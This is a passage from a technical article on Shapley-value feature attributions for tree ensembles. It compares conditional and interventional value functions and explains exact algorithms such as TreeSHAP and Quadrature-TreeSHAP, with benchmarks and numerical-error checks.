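Interventional values depend only on the function and the background data, so they satisfy implementation invariance. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* also proves that a tree's interventional values are step functions, like the tree itself. Extending every split threshold across the whole input space divides it into a grid, and all inputs in the same cell have the same attributions. Conditional values can vary with a feature's exact value inside a cell.

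The grid can be finer than the tree's own boxes. Tree A has a single leaf for all inputs with $x_1<0.3$, but on the correlated data the interventional values are (−0.175, −0.175) at (0, 0) and (−0.525, 0.175) at (0, 1). Both inputs get the score 0, but the applicant at (0, 1) passes the $x_2$ test and gets credit for it. Calculating these values requires the number of rows that pass the $x_2$ test overall. Tree A doesn't store that number because it never tests $x_2$ when the $x_1$ test fails. The interventional version therefore needs background data, unlike the path-dependent version.

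A feature that a tree never splits on gets zero interventional credit from that tree. Most trees in an ensemble use only some of the features, so a program can explain each tree using just those features and add up the results. On a superconductivity dataset with 81 features, the average tree used about 25 in an XGBoost model and 7.5 in a CatBoost model. Under the conditional rule, any of the 81 features might deserve credit from a tree, even if the tree never splits on it.

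### Credit for a feature the model does not use

The main objection to conditional values is that they can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example $f(x,y)=y^2$. In almost every row, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the mean output is about 2.5. One very rare row has $x=5$ and $y=5$, and its output is 25. Only that row has $x=5$, so $v(\{x\})=25$, the same as $v(\{y\})$. The two features therefore split the 22.5 difference between this output and the mean equally, and $x$ gets 11.25 even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

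The credit also depends on which features the analyst lists. If $y$ is the only feature listed, it gets the full 22.5. So if a program explains each tree in an ensemble using only the features that tree splits on, the summed results may not match the ensemble's conditional values. Sundararajan and Najmi found large discrepancies with just two trees of depth two.

Estimating the conditional average can also go badly wrong. Suppose it uses only training rows that match the explained input exactly, and every feature value is unique. Whichever feature is known first then identifies the row and gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. The seven unused features received credit, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten identical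 credit. Matching on similar values reduces this problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Better estimators can fix the noise, but not the credit for unused features, which follows from the definition. Whether that credit is a flaw depends on the purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index some credit, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. They suggest that this could help to detect bias when a lender has removed a sensitive feature but the model can reconstruct it from others. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would see the credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses the sensitive feature directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that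 an auditor could also find stand-ins for the feature by checking the correlations.

### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs. Combining the age of one applicant with the credit history of another can produce a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit. In the two-feature example, 12.5% of the real rows that pass $x_2$ fail $x_1$, but the interventional calculation of $v(\{2\})$ uses a mixture in which 30% fail $x_1$.

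This is a serious problem for trees because the training data hardly constrain a tree's predictions in regions without data. In the extreme case, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Suppose one tree splits only on $x_1$ and another only on $x_2$, at the same threshold. Both trees make the same prediction for every row that could occur, but the interventional rule gives all the credit to $x_1$ in the first and to $x_2$ in the second. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two functions differ on inputs where $x_1 \neq x_2$, even though such inputs can't occur. The conditional rule splits the credit equally in both trees.

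But that stability doesn't extend fully to ordinary correlated features, where equally accurate models can give different predictions for real rows too. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that conditional values are also unstable when the correlated features have equal causal effects. The paper averages interventional values over many different models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but does not make the hybrid inputs realistic.

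Defenders of interventional values reply that attribution concerns how the model responds to its inputs, even unrealistic ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base their case on the distinction between observing a value and setting it. Observing a high income changes what one should expect about the applicant's credit history, but typing a high income into the model's input field does not. They argue that dropping a feature from the model's input is like the second case, so absent features should keep their ordinary distribution. On this view, the SHAP software used the right average, the interventional one, but only as an approximation to the conditional average that its theory called for.

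The argument is convincing when the goal is to explain the model, but less so when someone wants to act on the result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that in the real world, changing one feature may change others. An applicant who takes a better-paid job may also pay off some debt, and an interventional value for income leaves out that indirect benefit. Conditional values do not solve this, since they include every correlation, causal or not. The paper's own version requires the analyst to supply information about what causes what.

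Sarpong and Commey report the opposing view of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who favor conditional values in risk management because the hybrid inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general, and they tested each on a task that suited it. For the first task, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and replaced each applicant's features with the average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its mean.

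In their other test, they tried to identify the genes behind a simulated drug response. They used real gene-expression data from leukemia patients, made the response depend on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model designed to use few features. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40, because the model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and conditional values spread the credit to the others. However, interventional values also found more of the genes when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Both tests used linear models, so they give little evidence of how large the differences would be for trees.

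The interventional rule is better for a declined loan applicant, who wants to know what the lender's model did. A reason that cites a feature the model doesn't use would be false. Conditional values are more useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, if there is enough data to estimate them.

### TreeHFD

In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) tries to avoid both objections by no longer requiring one number per feature. The Hoeffding decomposition writes the model as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair of features, and so on for larger groups. The decomposition is unique because each interaction must average to zero once any smaller group of its features is known. Anything a main effect can explain must therefore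 go into the main effect.

TreeHFD estimates the components for each tree by least squares, using real rows instead of hybrids. For the two-feature tree on the correlated data, the exact decomposition at (1, 1) is approximately

$$1 = 0.35 + 0.07 + 0.48 + 0.10$$

where 0.35 is the mean, 0.07 and 0.48 are the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0.10 is their interaction. Trees A and B give the same result. Bénard also proved that, for each tree, the features with no role in this decomposition are the same ones that have no role under the interventional rule, so a feature that the tree ignores gets nothing.

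In a simulation with six correlated features, path-dependent TreeSHAP, extended to interactions, was surprisingly closer to this decomposition than to the interventional or conditional targets for most components. Exceptions included one main effect that was closer to its interventional target. This gives path-dependent values some theoretical meaning, but they are noisy estimates of the decomposition. Bénard measured how much the main effects varied between neighboring inputs on nine real datasets, and TreeSHAP's varied more than TreeHFD's on all of them. For California house prices, the average variance was 0.05 for TreeSHAP and 0.0007 for TreeHFD.

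TreeHFD normally limits interactions to pairs of features, which left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance unexplained on the nine datasets. The computation it requires also grows quickly with the depth of the trees. To tell an applicant how much income mattered, someone must still decide how to treat the interaction. Splitting it equally in the example would give about (0.12, 0.53), but the decomposition does not require an equal split.

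### Choosing the baseline or the background data

Even after settling on the interventional rule, the analyst has to decide what to compare the explained input with. The interventional values (0.175, 0.475) at (1, 1) are an average of four very different comparisons:

| Background rows | Share | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass neither threshold | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass only $x_1$ | 35% | 0 | 1 |
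| Pass only $x_2$ | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Pass both | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.175 | 0.475 |

Most of the credit goes to $x_2$ because fewer background rows pass its test. If the analyst used only background rows that fail both tests, the two features would get equal credit. If the background contained only approved applicants, neither feature would get any credit, because there would be no difference in prediction to explain.

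For a declined applicant at (0, 1), a comparison with the whole population gives −0.525 for $x_1$ and 0.175 for $x_2$, which expl
 why the score is 0.35 below average. A comparison with approved applicants gives −1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which explains why this applicant was declined when they were not. The second comparison seems more useful for a refusal letter, since it identifies the one test the applicant failed.

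An analyst can also use the baseline to leave out features that nobody can change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the same age as the applicant, so that age gets zero attribution and the explanation covers only features the applicant can change. This suits an applicant who wants to improve the next application, but the explanation would be useless for auditing the model for age discrimination.

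The background rows can be real or artificial. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws each absent feature independently, so even the background rows are hybrids. In the two-feature example, this lowers the reference prediction from 0.35 to 0.28 and changes the attributions from (0.175, 0.475) to (0.21, 0.51). Analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest, which favors it for communication, but its attributions are measured from an average prediction that no real population has.

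Finally, the background sample must be large enough. When Liu and colleagues used 50 background rows instead of the full data, the importance of at least one leading component was off by more than 30% in 18 of their 96 datasets. With 100 rows, this happened in 9 datasets. They recommend repeating the calculation with a larger sample, such as 200 rows instead of 100, to see whether the results change.

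## Computing exact Shapley values for trees

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, only arithmetic remains, but the Shapley formula sums over $2^{n-1}$ subsets for each of the $n$ features. For the 81 features of the superconductivity dataset, that is about $10^{24}$ terms per feature, which would take a computer 38 million years at a billion terms per second.

Software computes exact Shapley values for boosted trees with hundreds of features in well under a millisecond per prediction. The leaves of a decision tree give it enough structure to avoid the usual exponential cost. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, give linear functions and decision trees as examples of models with enough structure to do this.

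### Each leaf is a product

Because Shapley values are linear, a program can compute them for each leaf separately and add them up. For a leaf with score $c$, the value function is

$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S)=c\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}q_j$$

The factor $p_j$ applies when feature $j$ is present. It is 1 if the explained input meets all the leaf's conditions on that feature, and 0 otherwise. The factor $q_j$ applies when the feature is absent, and it depends on the value function. For baseline Shapley, $q_j$ is 1 if the baseline meets all the leaf's conditions on feature $j$, and 0 otherwise. For the path-dependent version, $q_j$ is the share of training examples at the split on $j$ that take the branch toward the leaf. If several splits on the path to the leaf test $j$, $q_j$ is the product of their shares.

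In tree A on the correlated data, only one leaf has a nonzero score. The root sends 0.7 of the training examples toward that leaf, and the split on $x_2$ sends 0.5 of those to it. For the explained input (1, 1), each feature's factor is 1 when the feature is present, so $v(\varnothing)=0.7\times0.5=0.35$, $v(\{1\})=1\times0.5=0.50$ and $v(\{2\})=0.7\times1=0.70$. These are the path-dependent values in the earlier comparison.

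If no split on the path to the leaf tests feature $j$, then $p_j=q_j=1$, so the feature never changes the product. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove that dropping such features does not change the Shapley values of the others. This is because deleting them from a random order of all the features leaves the rest in random order.

The amount of computation for a leaf therefore depends on the number of distinct features on its path, not on the size of the dataset. In a tree of depth 6, a leaf involves at most 6 features and 64 subsets. Enumerating the subsets is practical at that depth, but not for deep trees. One of the models that Wettenstein and colleagues used in their benchmarks has leaves with up to 48 distinct features, or about $3\times10^{14}$ subsets.

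The conditional value function does not generally factor in this way. When features are correlated, the chance that the absent ones meet a leaf's conditions depends on all the known values together. The algorithms below therefore do not compute conditional Shapley values.

Exact tree algorithms add up contributions from leaves, so they explain the raw score of a boosted classifier, not its probability. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that computing exact Shapley values on the probability scale is #P-hard in general, even for logistic regression with independent features. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known.

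### TreeSHAP step by step

The path-dependent algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018 avoids listing subsets by grouping them by size. Subsets of the same size have the same Shapley weight, so it is enough to know the total for each size. With $m$ distinct features on the way to the current node, TreeSHAP keeps a list $W_0,\dots,W_m$, where

$$W_k=\frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{(m+1)!}\sum_{|S|=k}\;\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}q_j$$

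The fractions are the Shapley weights for a game with one more player than the list has features. When the program removes a feature to compute its attribution, the weights become correct for the $m$ features on the path.

1. The program starts at the root with no features and the list $(1)$.
2. At each split, it goes down both branches. For each branch it finds the factors $p$ and $q$ of the split's feature and adds the feature to a copy of the list:

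$$W_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{m+1-k}{m+2}\,q\,W_k+\frac{k}{m+2}\,p\,W_{k-1}$$

3. If an earlier split tested the same feature, the program first removes that feature by running the update backward. It then multiplies the old factors by the new ones and adds the feature again.
4. At a leaf, the program removes each feature in turn from a copy of the complete list and sums what remains. It multiplies this sum by $c\,(p_i-q_i)$ and adds the result to the attribution of feature $i$.

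The update has two terms, one with $q$ for the subsets of size $k$ that leave out the new feature and one with $p$ for those that contain it. The fractions adjust the Shapley weights for the longer list.

For tree A, the program only needs to follow the path to the leaf with score 1, because the other leaves contribute nothing. Adding $x_1$, with $p=1$ and $q=0.7$, turns the list $(1)$ into $(0.35,\,0.5)$. Adding $x_2$, with $p=1$ and $q=0.5$, gives $(0.117,\,0.2,\,0.333)$. At the leaf, removing $x_1$ leaves $(0.25,\,0.5)$, which sums to 0.75, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $0.75\times(1-0.7)=0.225$. Removing $x_2$ leaves $(0.35,\,0.5)$, which sums to 0.85, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $0.85\times(1-0.5)=0.425$. Both match the values computed earlier from the four subsets.

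In a tree of depth $D$, a leaf involves at most $D$ features, and removing one takes at most about $D$ steps, so the work per leaf is proportional to $D^2$. For $M$ predictions from $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each, the total is $O(MTLD^2)$. With 1,000 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves, this comes to about 2.3 million steps per prediction.

Later software reduced the computing time. GPUTreeSHAP runs the same calculation in parallel on graphics processors. FastTreeSHAP v2 and Woodelf reduce the time per prediction to $O(TLD)$, but Wettenstein and colleagues point out that they need a preparatory step that grows exponentially with depth. This step is worthwhile for millions of predictions from shallow trees but impractical for deep ones.

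### The leaf rule for interventional values

With a single baseline, the calculation is simpler because every factor is 0 or 1. Each feature on the way to a leaf then falls into one of four groups:

- If both inputs meet the leaf's conditions on the feature, it makes no difference and drops out.
- If neither input meets them, no mixture of the two inputs can reach the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.
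- If only the explained input's value meets them, the feature must be present for the leaf to be reached. Let $A$ be the set of these features and $a$ their number.
- If only the baseline's value meets them, the feature must be absent. Let $B$ be the set of these features and $b$ their number.

So the leaf's value function is $c$ when $S$ contains all of $A$ and none of $B$, and 0 otherwise. Now let the $a+b$ features arrive in random order. A feature in $A$ turns the leaf on if it arrives after all the others in $A$ and before everything in $B$. There are $(a-1)!$ ways to order the features before it and $b!$ ways to order those after it, out of $(a+b)!$ orders in total. A feature in $B$ turns the leaf off if it arrives right after all of $A$, which happens in $a!\,(b-1)!$ orders. The attributions from this leaf are therefore

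$$\phi_i=\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,c\quad\text{for } i\in A,\qquad \phi_i=-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,c\quad\text{for } i\in B$$

If $b=0$ and $a>0$, only the explained input reaches the leaf, and the features in $A$ share the leaf's score equally. If $a=0$ and $b>0$, only the baseline reaches the leaf, and the features in $B$ share the negative of that score equally. If both numbers are positive, neither input reaches the leaf, and the positive and negative credits sum to zero. Such leaves still affect individual attributions because mixtures of the two inputs can reach them.

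For the two-feature tree with the explained input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), both features belong to $A$ for the leaf with score 1, so each gets $1!\,0!/2!=\tfrac12$, as before. Laberge and Pequignot find the same equal split for a similar function with both thresholds at zero.

The explained input (0, 1) tests the rule for $B$ as well. This applicant fails the $x_1$ test and passes the $x_2$ test. On the correlated background data, the leaf with score 1 gives:

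| Background rows | Share | $A$ | $B$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass neither threshold | 25% | leaf out of reach | | 0 | 0 |
| Pass only $x_1$ | 35% | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass only $x_2$ | 5% | leaf out of reach | | 0 | 0 |
| Pass both | 35% | none | $x_1$ | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | | | −0.525 | 0.175 |

These are the interventional values reported earlier for that applicant. In the second row, the applicant and the background row both score 0, yet $x_1$ and $x_2$ get credits of −0.5 and 0.5. These credits come from the hybrid input (1, 1), which combines the background row's $x_1$ with the applicant's $x_2$ and scores 1.

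A program can avoid examining every leaf by sending both inputs down the tree together. Where they take the same branch, it skips the other, because no mixture of the two inputs can go there. Where they separate, it follows both branches, adding the split's feature to $A$ on the explained input's branch and to $B$ on the baseline's branch. If a later split on the same path tests that feature again, the program follows only the branch taken by the input it already assigned the feature to.

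Within $A$, all features get the same credit from a given leaf, and likewise within $B$. The program can therefore pass two running totals back up the tree and credit each feature at the split where it joined $A$ or $B$. The work per tree is at most proportional to the number of leaves, with no extra factor for depth. But the program has to repeat this work for each background row. For 1,000 trees of 64 leaves and 200 background rows, that is up to 12.8 million leaf visits per prediction.

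Lundberg and colleagues published their interventional algorithm without proving it correct. Laberge and Pequignot proved it correct and extended it to categorical features stored as several yes-or-no columns. Their version treats all the columns for, say, an applicant's occupation as one feature. Otherwise, the calculation mixes columns from different people and creates applicants with two occupations or none.

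### The gradient that a tree does have

The newest algorithms rest on a different way of writing the Shapley value. Instead of including a feature or leaving it out, suppose that each feature $j$ is included independently with probability $z_j$. The expected value function is

$$F(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\;\prod_{j\in S}z_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-z_j)\;v(S)$$

This is the multilinear extension of $v$, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. It equals $v$ at the corners of the cube, where every $z_j$ is 0 or 1. Between the corners it is a polynomial that is linear in each $z_j$ when the others stay fixed. Its partial derivative with respect to $z_i$ is therefore the difference between its values at $z_i=1$ and $z_i=0$, which is the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$ when the other features are included at random.

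Owen's result is that the Shapley value is the average of this derivative along the diagonal, where all the inclusion probabilities are equal:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(t,t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

To see why, suppose each feature arrives at a time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The features then arrive in random order, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$. The expected marginal contribution of $i$ is then the derivative at $(t,\dots,t)$, and averaging over $t$ gives the integral. This matches the Shapley formula because exactly a given set of $s$ other features has arrived with probability $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$, whose integral is the Shapley weight $s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$.

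The formula is integrated gradients applied to $F$ instead of the model, with the baseline $(0,\dots,0)$, where no feature is known, and the explained input $(1,\dots,1)$, where all features are known. For the two-feature tree with baseline (0, 0), the value function is 1 only when both features are present, so $F(z_1,z_2)=z_1z_2$. This is the same function as the smooth $x_1x_2$, for which IG gave (½, ½), and these are also the tree's baseline Shapley values.

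A tree therefore has a useful gradient with respect to its inclusion probabilities, although its gradient with respect to the inputs is zero. The slope of $F$ measures how the expected output changes as $x_1$ becomes more likely to be known, not how the output would change if the applicant's income were slightly higher. The slope also depends on the value function.

For a single leaf, $F$ is also a product, so the integral takes a simple form:

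$$\phi_i=c\,(p_i-q_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-t)\,q_j+t\,p_j\bigr]\,dt$$

The product runs over the other features on the path to the leaf. In the path-dependent example, the integrand for $x_1$ is $0.5\,(1-t)+t$, which integrates to 0.75. This equals the sum TreeSHAP computed after removing $x_1$ from its list. With a single baseline, each feature in $A$ has the factor $t$ and each feature in $B$ has the factor $1-t$. For a feature in $A$, the integral of $t^{a-1}(1-t)^b$ is $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$, which matches the leaf rule.

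### Linear TreeShap and shared work between leaves

TreeSHAP repeats much of its work, because neighboring leaves share most of the splits above them. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces this repetition with polynomial arithmetic. It represents each leaf by a polynomial whose coefficients are the totals for each subset size. For the leaf with score 1 in tree A, the polynomial is

$$(0.7+y)(0.5+y)=0.35+1.2\,y+y^2$$

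The coefficients are $v(\varnothing)$, $v(\{1\})+v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$. Dividing by $(0.7+y)$ removes $x_1$ and leaves $0.5+y$. The Shapley weights for two features are ½ and ½, and applying them to the coefficients of $0.5+y$ gives 0.75 again.

The algorithm is faster because it adds up the polynomials of many leaves before applying the weights. Leaves with different numbers of features need different weights, so their polynomials can't be added directly. But multiplying a polynomial by $(1+y)$ is the same as adding a feature that makes no difference. In the example, $(0.5+y)(1+y)=0.5+1.5y+y^2$, and the weights for three features (⅓, ⅙ and ⅓) again give 0.75. The algorithm can therefore pad the polynomials of all the leaves below a split to the same length, add them up, and apply the weights once. This reduces the running time from $O(LD^2)$ to $O(LD)$ per tree and prediction.

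To multiply polynomials quickly, the algorithm stores their values at a set of points instead of their coefficients. Its weakness is that converting the values back to coefficients means inverting a matrix, which can greatly magnify small rounding errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports that the matrix's condition number, which bounds how much relative errors can be magnified, is already over 100,000 at depth 20 and grows exponentially with depth.

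### Integration at a few points

The coefficients are unnecessary because the Shapley value is the integral of a polynomial, which Gauss–Legendre quadrature can compute exactly as a weighted average of the polynomial's values at a few well-chosen points. With $k$ points, the quadrature is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2k-1$. If a leaf involves $d$ distinct features, the integrand has degree at most $d-1$, so about $d/2$ points are enough.

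For example, suppose a function outputs 1 only when three features all pass their thresholds, and the baseline fails all three tests. The integrand for each feature is $t^2$. Evaluating it only at $t=0.5$ gives 0.25, but averaging its values at $t=0.211$ and $t=0.789$ gives (0.045 + 0.622)/2 = 0.333, the exact Shapley value.

Two algorithms from 2026 apply this to the path-dependent value function. TreeGrad, by Li and colleagues, computes the gradient of $F$ for all features at any one point in time proportional to the number of leaves. Their TreeGrad-Shap runs TreeGrad at several points, equal in number to half the tree's levels, rounded up. This is enough to make the result exact apart from rounding error, and it takes $O(LD)$ time.

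Quadrature-TreeSHAP, by Wettenstein and colleagues, always uses eight quadrature points, so its running time is almost independent of tree depth. The result is exact if no leaf involves more than 16 distinct features, which was true for ten of their twelve benchmark models. In the other two, leaves involve up to 18 and 48 features, so the result is in theory an approximation. In practice, the eight-point results agreed with TreeGrad-Shap's exact ones to within $2\times10^{-11}$ on all nine models that both programs could handle, including those two. This difference is far smaller than the rounding error in the single-precision numbers that XGBoost returns.

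Both algorithms traverse the tree only once. On the way down, the program multiplies the factors $(1-t)q_j+tp_j$ separately for each value of $t$. If a split tests a feature again, the program divides out the old factor and multiplies by the new one. This division is safe because every $t$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and every path-dependent $q_j$ is positive, so no factor is zero. On the way back up, the program adds the products from all the leaves below each split and credits the split's feature.

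QuadraSHAP uses the same integral for any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature, which also lets it compute interventional Shapley values for trees. Its main addition is an error bound, which the program computes in advance to choose how many integration points it needs for a given tolerance. The bound helps little with trees, because the path to a leaf rarely has more than a few dozen features, but it greatly speeds up explanations of some other models. For a survival model with 396,065 features, exact integration took 311 seconds per explanation, while about 50 points met a tolerance of one millionth in 0.36 seconds.

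### Measured speed

Wettenstein and colleagues compared Quadrature-TreeSHAP with the older TreeSHAP code on twelve XGBoost models trained on four datasets: Adult (predicting income from census data), California house prices, CovType (forest cover types) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). For each dataset they trained a small model, a large one, and a "sparse" one with up to 512 leaves per tree and no fixed depth. The times below are for 1,000 predictions on a CPU.

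| Model | Tree depth | Most distinct features per leaf | TreeSHAP (s) | Quadrature-TreeSHAP (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, small | 6 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.06 |
| California, large | 16 | 8 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 3.78 |
| Adult, large | 16 | 14 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 16 | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparse | 52 | 48 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 10.59 |

As theory predicts, Quadrature-TreeSHAP's speedup over TreeSHAP grows with the number of distinct features per leaf, because TreeSHAP's lists get longer while Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight points. For small trees, there is little or no speedup. On a GPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP, which cannot handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

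Mohammadi and colleagues timed the computation of Shapley values for random forests that classify short texts. On the four datasets where the trees reached a depth of 100, TreeSHAP took 176 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction, Linear TreeShap took 11 to 87, and QuadraSHAP took 10 to 61. Most of the speedup over TreeSHAP therefore comes from sharing work between leaves, which Linear TreeShap already did. Quadrature adds a smaller speedup, and its main benefit is accuracy.

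All these benchmarks come from the developers of the winning programs. The implementation can also matter as much as the method. On a GPU, QuadraSHAP was up to 62 times as fast as XGBoost's version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP, although both evaluate essentially the same polynomials. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the difference to engineering. For example, their program keeps the tree in the GPU's memory, while XGBoost rebuilds and transfers it for every call. XGBoost was faster for a forest of 32 trees with 100 features and a batch of 64 predictions.

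Most people will get the new algorithm without choosing it, because XGBoost's commands haven't changed. The SHAP library passes on path-dependent requests for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so its users get the faster version too.

### Numerical error

The algorithms are exact in theory, but computers round numbers as they calculate, and for deep trees the rounding errors can make the results badly wrong. Completeness provides a simple check, because if the attributions have the wrong sum, at least one of them must be wrong.

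In the text-classification forests with trees of depth 100, the sums of TreeSHAP's attributions were off by about $10^9$, although a forest's predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. Linear TreeShap's sums were off by at least $10^{186}$. QuadraSHAP's error was at most $10^{-13}$. These large errors did not occur in a fifth forest, which classified film reviews with trees no deeper than 20.

A completeness check misses errors that cancel out, so it helps to also compare individual attributions with known values. Li and colleagues did this on a click-prediction dataset with 11 features, few enough to enumerate all 2,048 subsets. Averaged over five inputs, Linear TreeShap's error was up to $10^{15}$ times as large as TreeGrad-Shap's. Five inputs from one dataset is a small sample, but the matrix is ill-conditioned regardless of the data.

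TreeSHAP has a related problem when it removes a feature from its list. It undoes earlier additions by subtraction, and subtracting nearly equal numbers loses most of their accurate digits. Wettenstein and colleagues increased the maximum tree depth on Fashion-MNIST and found that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond 32 levels. Quadrature-TreeSHAP stayed accurate with six points, and using more than eight brought no visible improvement. It avoids the problem because it multiplies only positive factors and uses positive weights in its final average.

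Boosted trees usually have a depth of around 6 to 10, where the original TreeSHAP is accurate. Inaccurate attributions are a greater risk for random forests, because scikit-learn grows their trees without a depth limit by default. Anyone who has explained a deep forest with an older program can check whether the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

### Other uses of the same gradient

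The multilinear extension also gives interactions between features. The mixed second derivative of $F$ with respect to $z_i$ and $z_j$ measures how much knowing one feature changes the marginal contribution of the other, and its average along the diagonal is the pair's Shapley interaction value. In the two-feature tree with baseline (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, so $F=z_1z_2$ and this derivative is 1 everywhere. Wettenstein and colleagues computed pairwise values 3.8 to 58 times as fast as the older code on a CPU.

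Li and colleagues built TreeGrad mainly for ranking features. They look for a set $S$ of features that maximizes $v(S)$ while minimizing the value of the remaining features. Their program, TreeGrad-Ranker, starts with every feature's inclusion probability at ½ and repeatedly moves the probabilities in the direction that improves this objective. Each feature's score is its average gradient over these steps.

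They argue against using Shapley values for this because any linear attribution method compresses $2^n$ subset values into $n$ numbers. They prove that with more than three features, there are always two subsets for which such attributions are no better than chance at identifying which does better on the objective.

On nine datasets, TreeGrad-Ranker clearly beat Shapley values and similar methods on a test that measures how fast the prediction rises as features are added in ranked order. It was competitive on the reverse test, which is meant to find the features that lower the prediction. TreeGrad-Ranker optimizes an objective closely related to both tests, which makes these results less surprising. Its scores do not generally satisfy completeness or linearity, so they suit someone who wants a short list of influential features rather than a breakdown of the prediction.

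Fast Shapley values for trees can also help explain other models. Witter and colleagues evaluate an arbitrary model's value function on a random sample of subsets of features and train boosted trees to predict the results. They then compute the trees' Shapley values exactly and use the sampled prediction errors to correct them. Across eight datasets, the average error was up to 3.4 times lower than the best previous estimator's. With few samples, the trees fit poorly, and Kernel SHAP, an older method based on linear regression, did better.

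## Integrated gradients for step functions: adding up jumps at split thresholds

IG gives a tree zero attributions because an ordinary integral leaves out the jumps. One way to recover the missing credit is to smooth each jump slightly, apply IG to the smoothed function, and track how the attributions change as the smoothing gets narrower.

### Smoothing a jump

If a function of one feature jumps from $a$ to $b$ at the threshold $c$, we can replace the jump with a straight ramp of width $\varepsilon$ centered on $c$. The ramp has slope $(b-a)/\varepsilon$, so the integral of the slope across the ramp is $b-a$. For a jump from 0 to 1, a ramp of width 0.1 has slope 10 and a ramp of width 0.001 has slope 1,000, but the integral is 1 in both cases. As the ramp narrows, the slope concentrates at the threshold while its integral stays equal to the jump.

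The limit is the step function's distributional derivative, $(b-a)\,\delta(x-c)$, where the Dirac delta $\delta$ has total weight 1, all of it at zero. This derivative has no ordinary value at the threshold, but IG uses only its integral, which is well defined.

Completeness holds for the ramp because it is continuous and integrating its slope gives its total rise. If the whole ramp lies between the baseline and the explained input, IG therefore gives the feature exactly $b-a$ at every width, so the limit is also $b-a$.

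With several features, the attributions depend on how the step function is smoothed. Merrill and colleagues replace each jump with a ramp that changes only with the feature used in the split. That feature then has the only nonzero derivative, so it gets the whole jump. They point out that other sequences of smooth functions approach the same step function but divide the credit differently, and they justify their choice with axioms.

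In the two-feature tree, suppose a ramp of width 0.1 replaces each of the two conditions, and the smoothed output is the product of the ramps. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ramp for $x_1$ rises between 0.25 and 0.35. The ramp for $x_2$ is still at 0 there, so the product doesn't change and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0. The ramp for $x_2$ rises between 0.55 and 0.65, where the ramp for $x_1$ is at 1, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 1. Narrower ramps also give (0, 1).

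The attributions change when the ramps are wide enough to overlap. At a width of 0.6, the attributions are (0.125, 0.875), and they explain a much smoother function than the tree.

### The crossing sum

The general rule follows from the same limit. Along the straight-line path, feature $i$ reaches a threshold $c$ when $\alpha$ equals

$$t=\frac{c-x'_i}{x_i-x'_i}$$

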